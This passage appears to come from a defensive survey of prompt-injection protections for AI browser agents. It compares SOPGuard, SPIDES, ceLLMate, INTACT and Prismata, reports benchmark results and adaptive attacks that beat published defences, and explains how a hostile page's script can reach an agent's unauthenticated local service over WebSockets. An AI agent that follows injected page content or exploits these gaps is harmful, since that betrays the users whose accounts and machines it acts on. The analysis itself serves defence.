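|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | The browser, which compares origins | Before the agent types data from another origin | Asks, if the figure has the right label |
| SPIDES | Website operators label content; the user lists trusted sites | When untrusted content may have influenced a restricted action | Hides the comment; asks if the agent has read it |
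| ceLLMate | Website developers or a trusted third party | Once, before the agent starts | Allows it if the task permits replies |
| INTACT | Web standards, with the same rules for every site | Before the agent acts on third-party content | Outside its scope |

SOPGuard handles this case most directly. SPIDES covers more kinds of attack, but both the bank and the forum would have to label their pages. ceLLMate would stop a hijacked agent from making a payment at the bank if the task only required reading, so it could be used alongside either system.

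### A guarantee and a zero are different claims

If its labels and other assumptions are correct, SPIDES guarantees that untrusted content can't influence an important action without the user's approval, however badly the model behaves. The test on MicroNet checked that the software enforces this rule, but only in the cases tested.

SOPGuard's zero on the benchmark doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere, because its protection partly depends on a model identifying its own sources correctly. ceLLMate blocked 12 attacks under a policy that forbade all 12 actions, so the test shows that the blocking works, but not what share of real attacks would require a forbidden action.

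Narisetty and colleagues warn against reading too much into low benchmark numbers. Other researchers designed new attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped nearly every attack. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Those defences worked inside the model or tried to recognise hostile text, so systems that enforce fixed rules may not be as vulnerable. In a small test of one such system, Progent, a tailored attack did no better than the standard ones, but the test used a weak model and a single style of attack.

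The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and the weakest assumption is that the labels are correct. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, a system that trusts user input will label it as trusted. SPIDES treats anything unlabeled on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if an operator forgets to label the comment section, SPIDES will trust comments written by attackers. Iqbal notes that a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6% in an earlier system that hides untrusted content in a similar way.

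*Prismata* tries to remove the need for websites to supply labels by having a model infer them. The model labels each page element using only that element and the ones enclosing it, which leaves attackers few places from which to influence a label. Villa, Tan and colleagues report that this reduced attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. In a sample from more than 1,500 popular sites, about 0.1% of the paths they examined could still expose the model to an attacker's text when it was choosing a label.

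### Why labels do not protect a local service

None of these systems would protect an AI agent's local service that accepts commands without a login. They control what the agent does with a page, but in the OpenClaw, Cline and AutoGen Studio attacks, the page's own script contacted the service.

Suppose AutoGen Studio's summarising agent had used SPIDES. When the user supplies a page's address and asks for a summary, SPIDES lets the agent open the page because nothing untrusted has influenced the agent yet. The page's script then runs in the browser and connects to the local service, even if SPIDES hides all of the page's text from the model.

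SOPGuard would not detect the connection either, because the agent hasn't typed anything. INTACT's threat model excludes attacks that a script can carry out without the agent's help. ceLLMate comes closest because it inspects requests from the agent's browser, but these attacks used WebSockets, which it doesn't check. In the OpenClaw and Cline cases, the hostile page was in the user's ordinary browser, where the agent's controls might not have been running.
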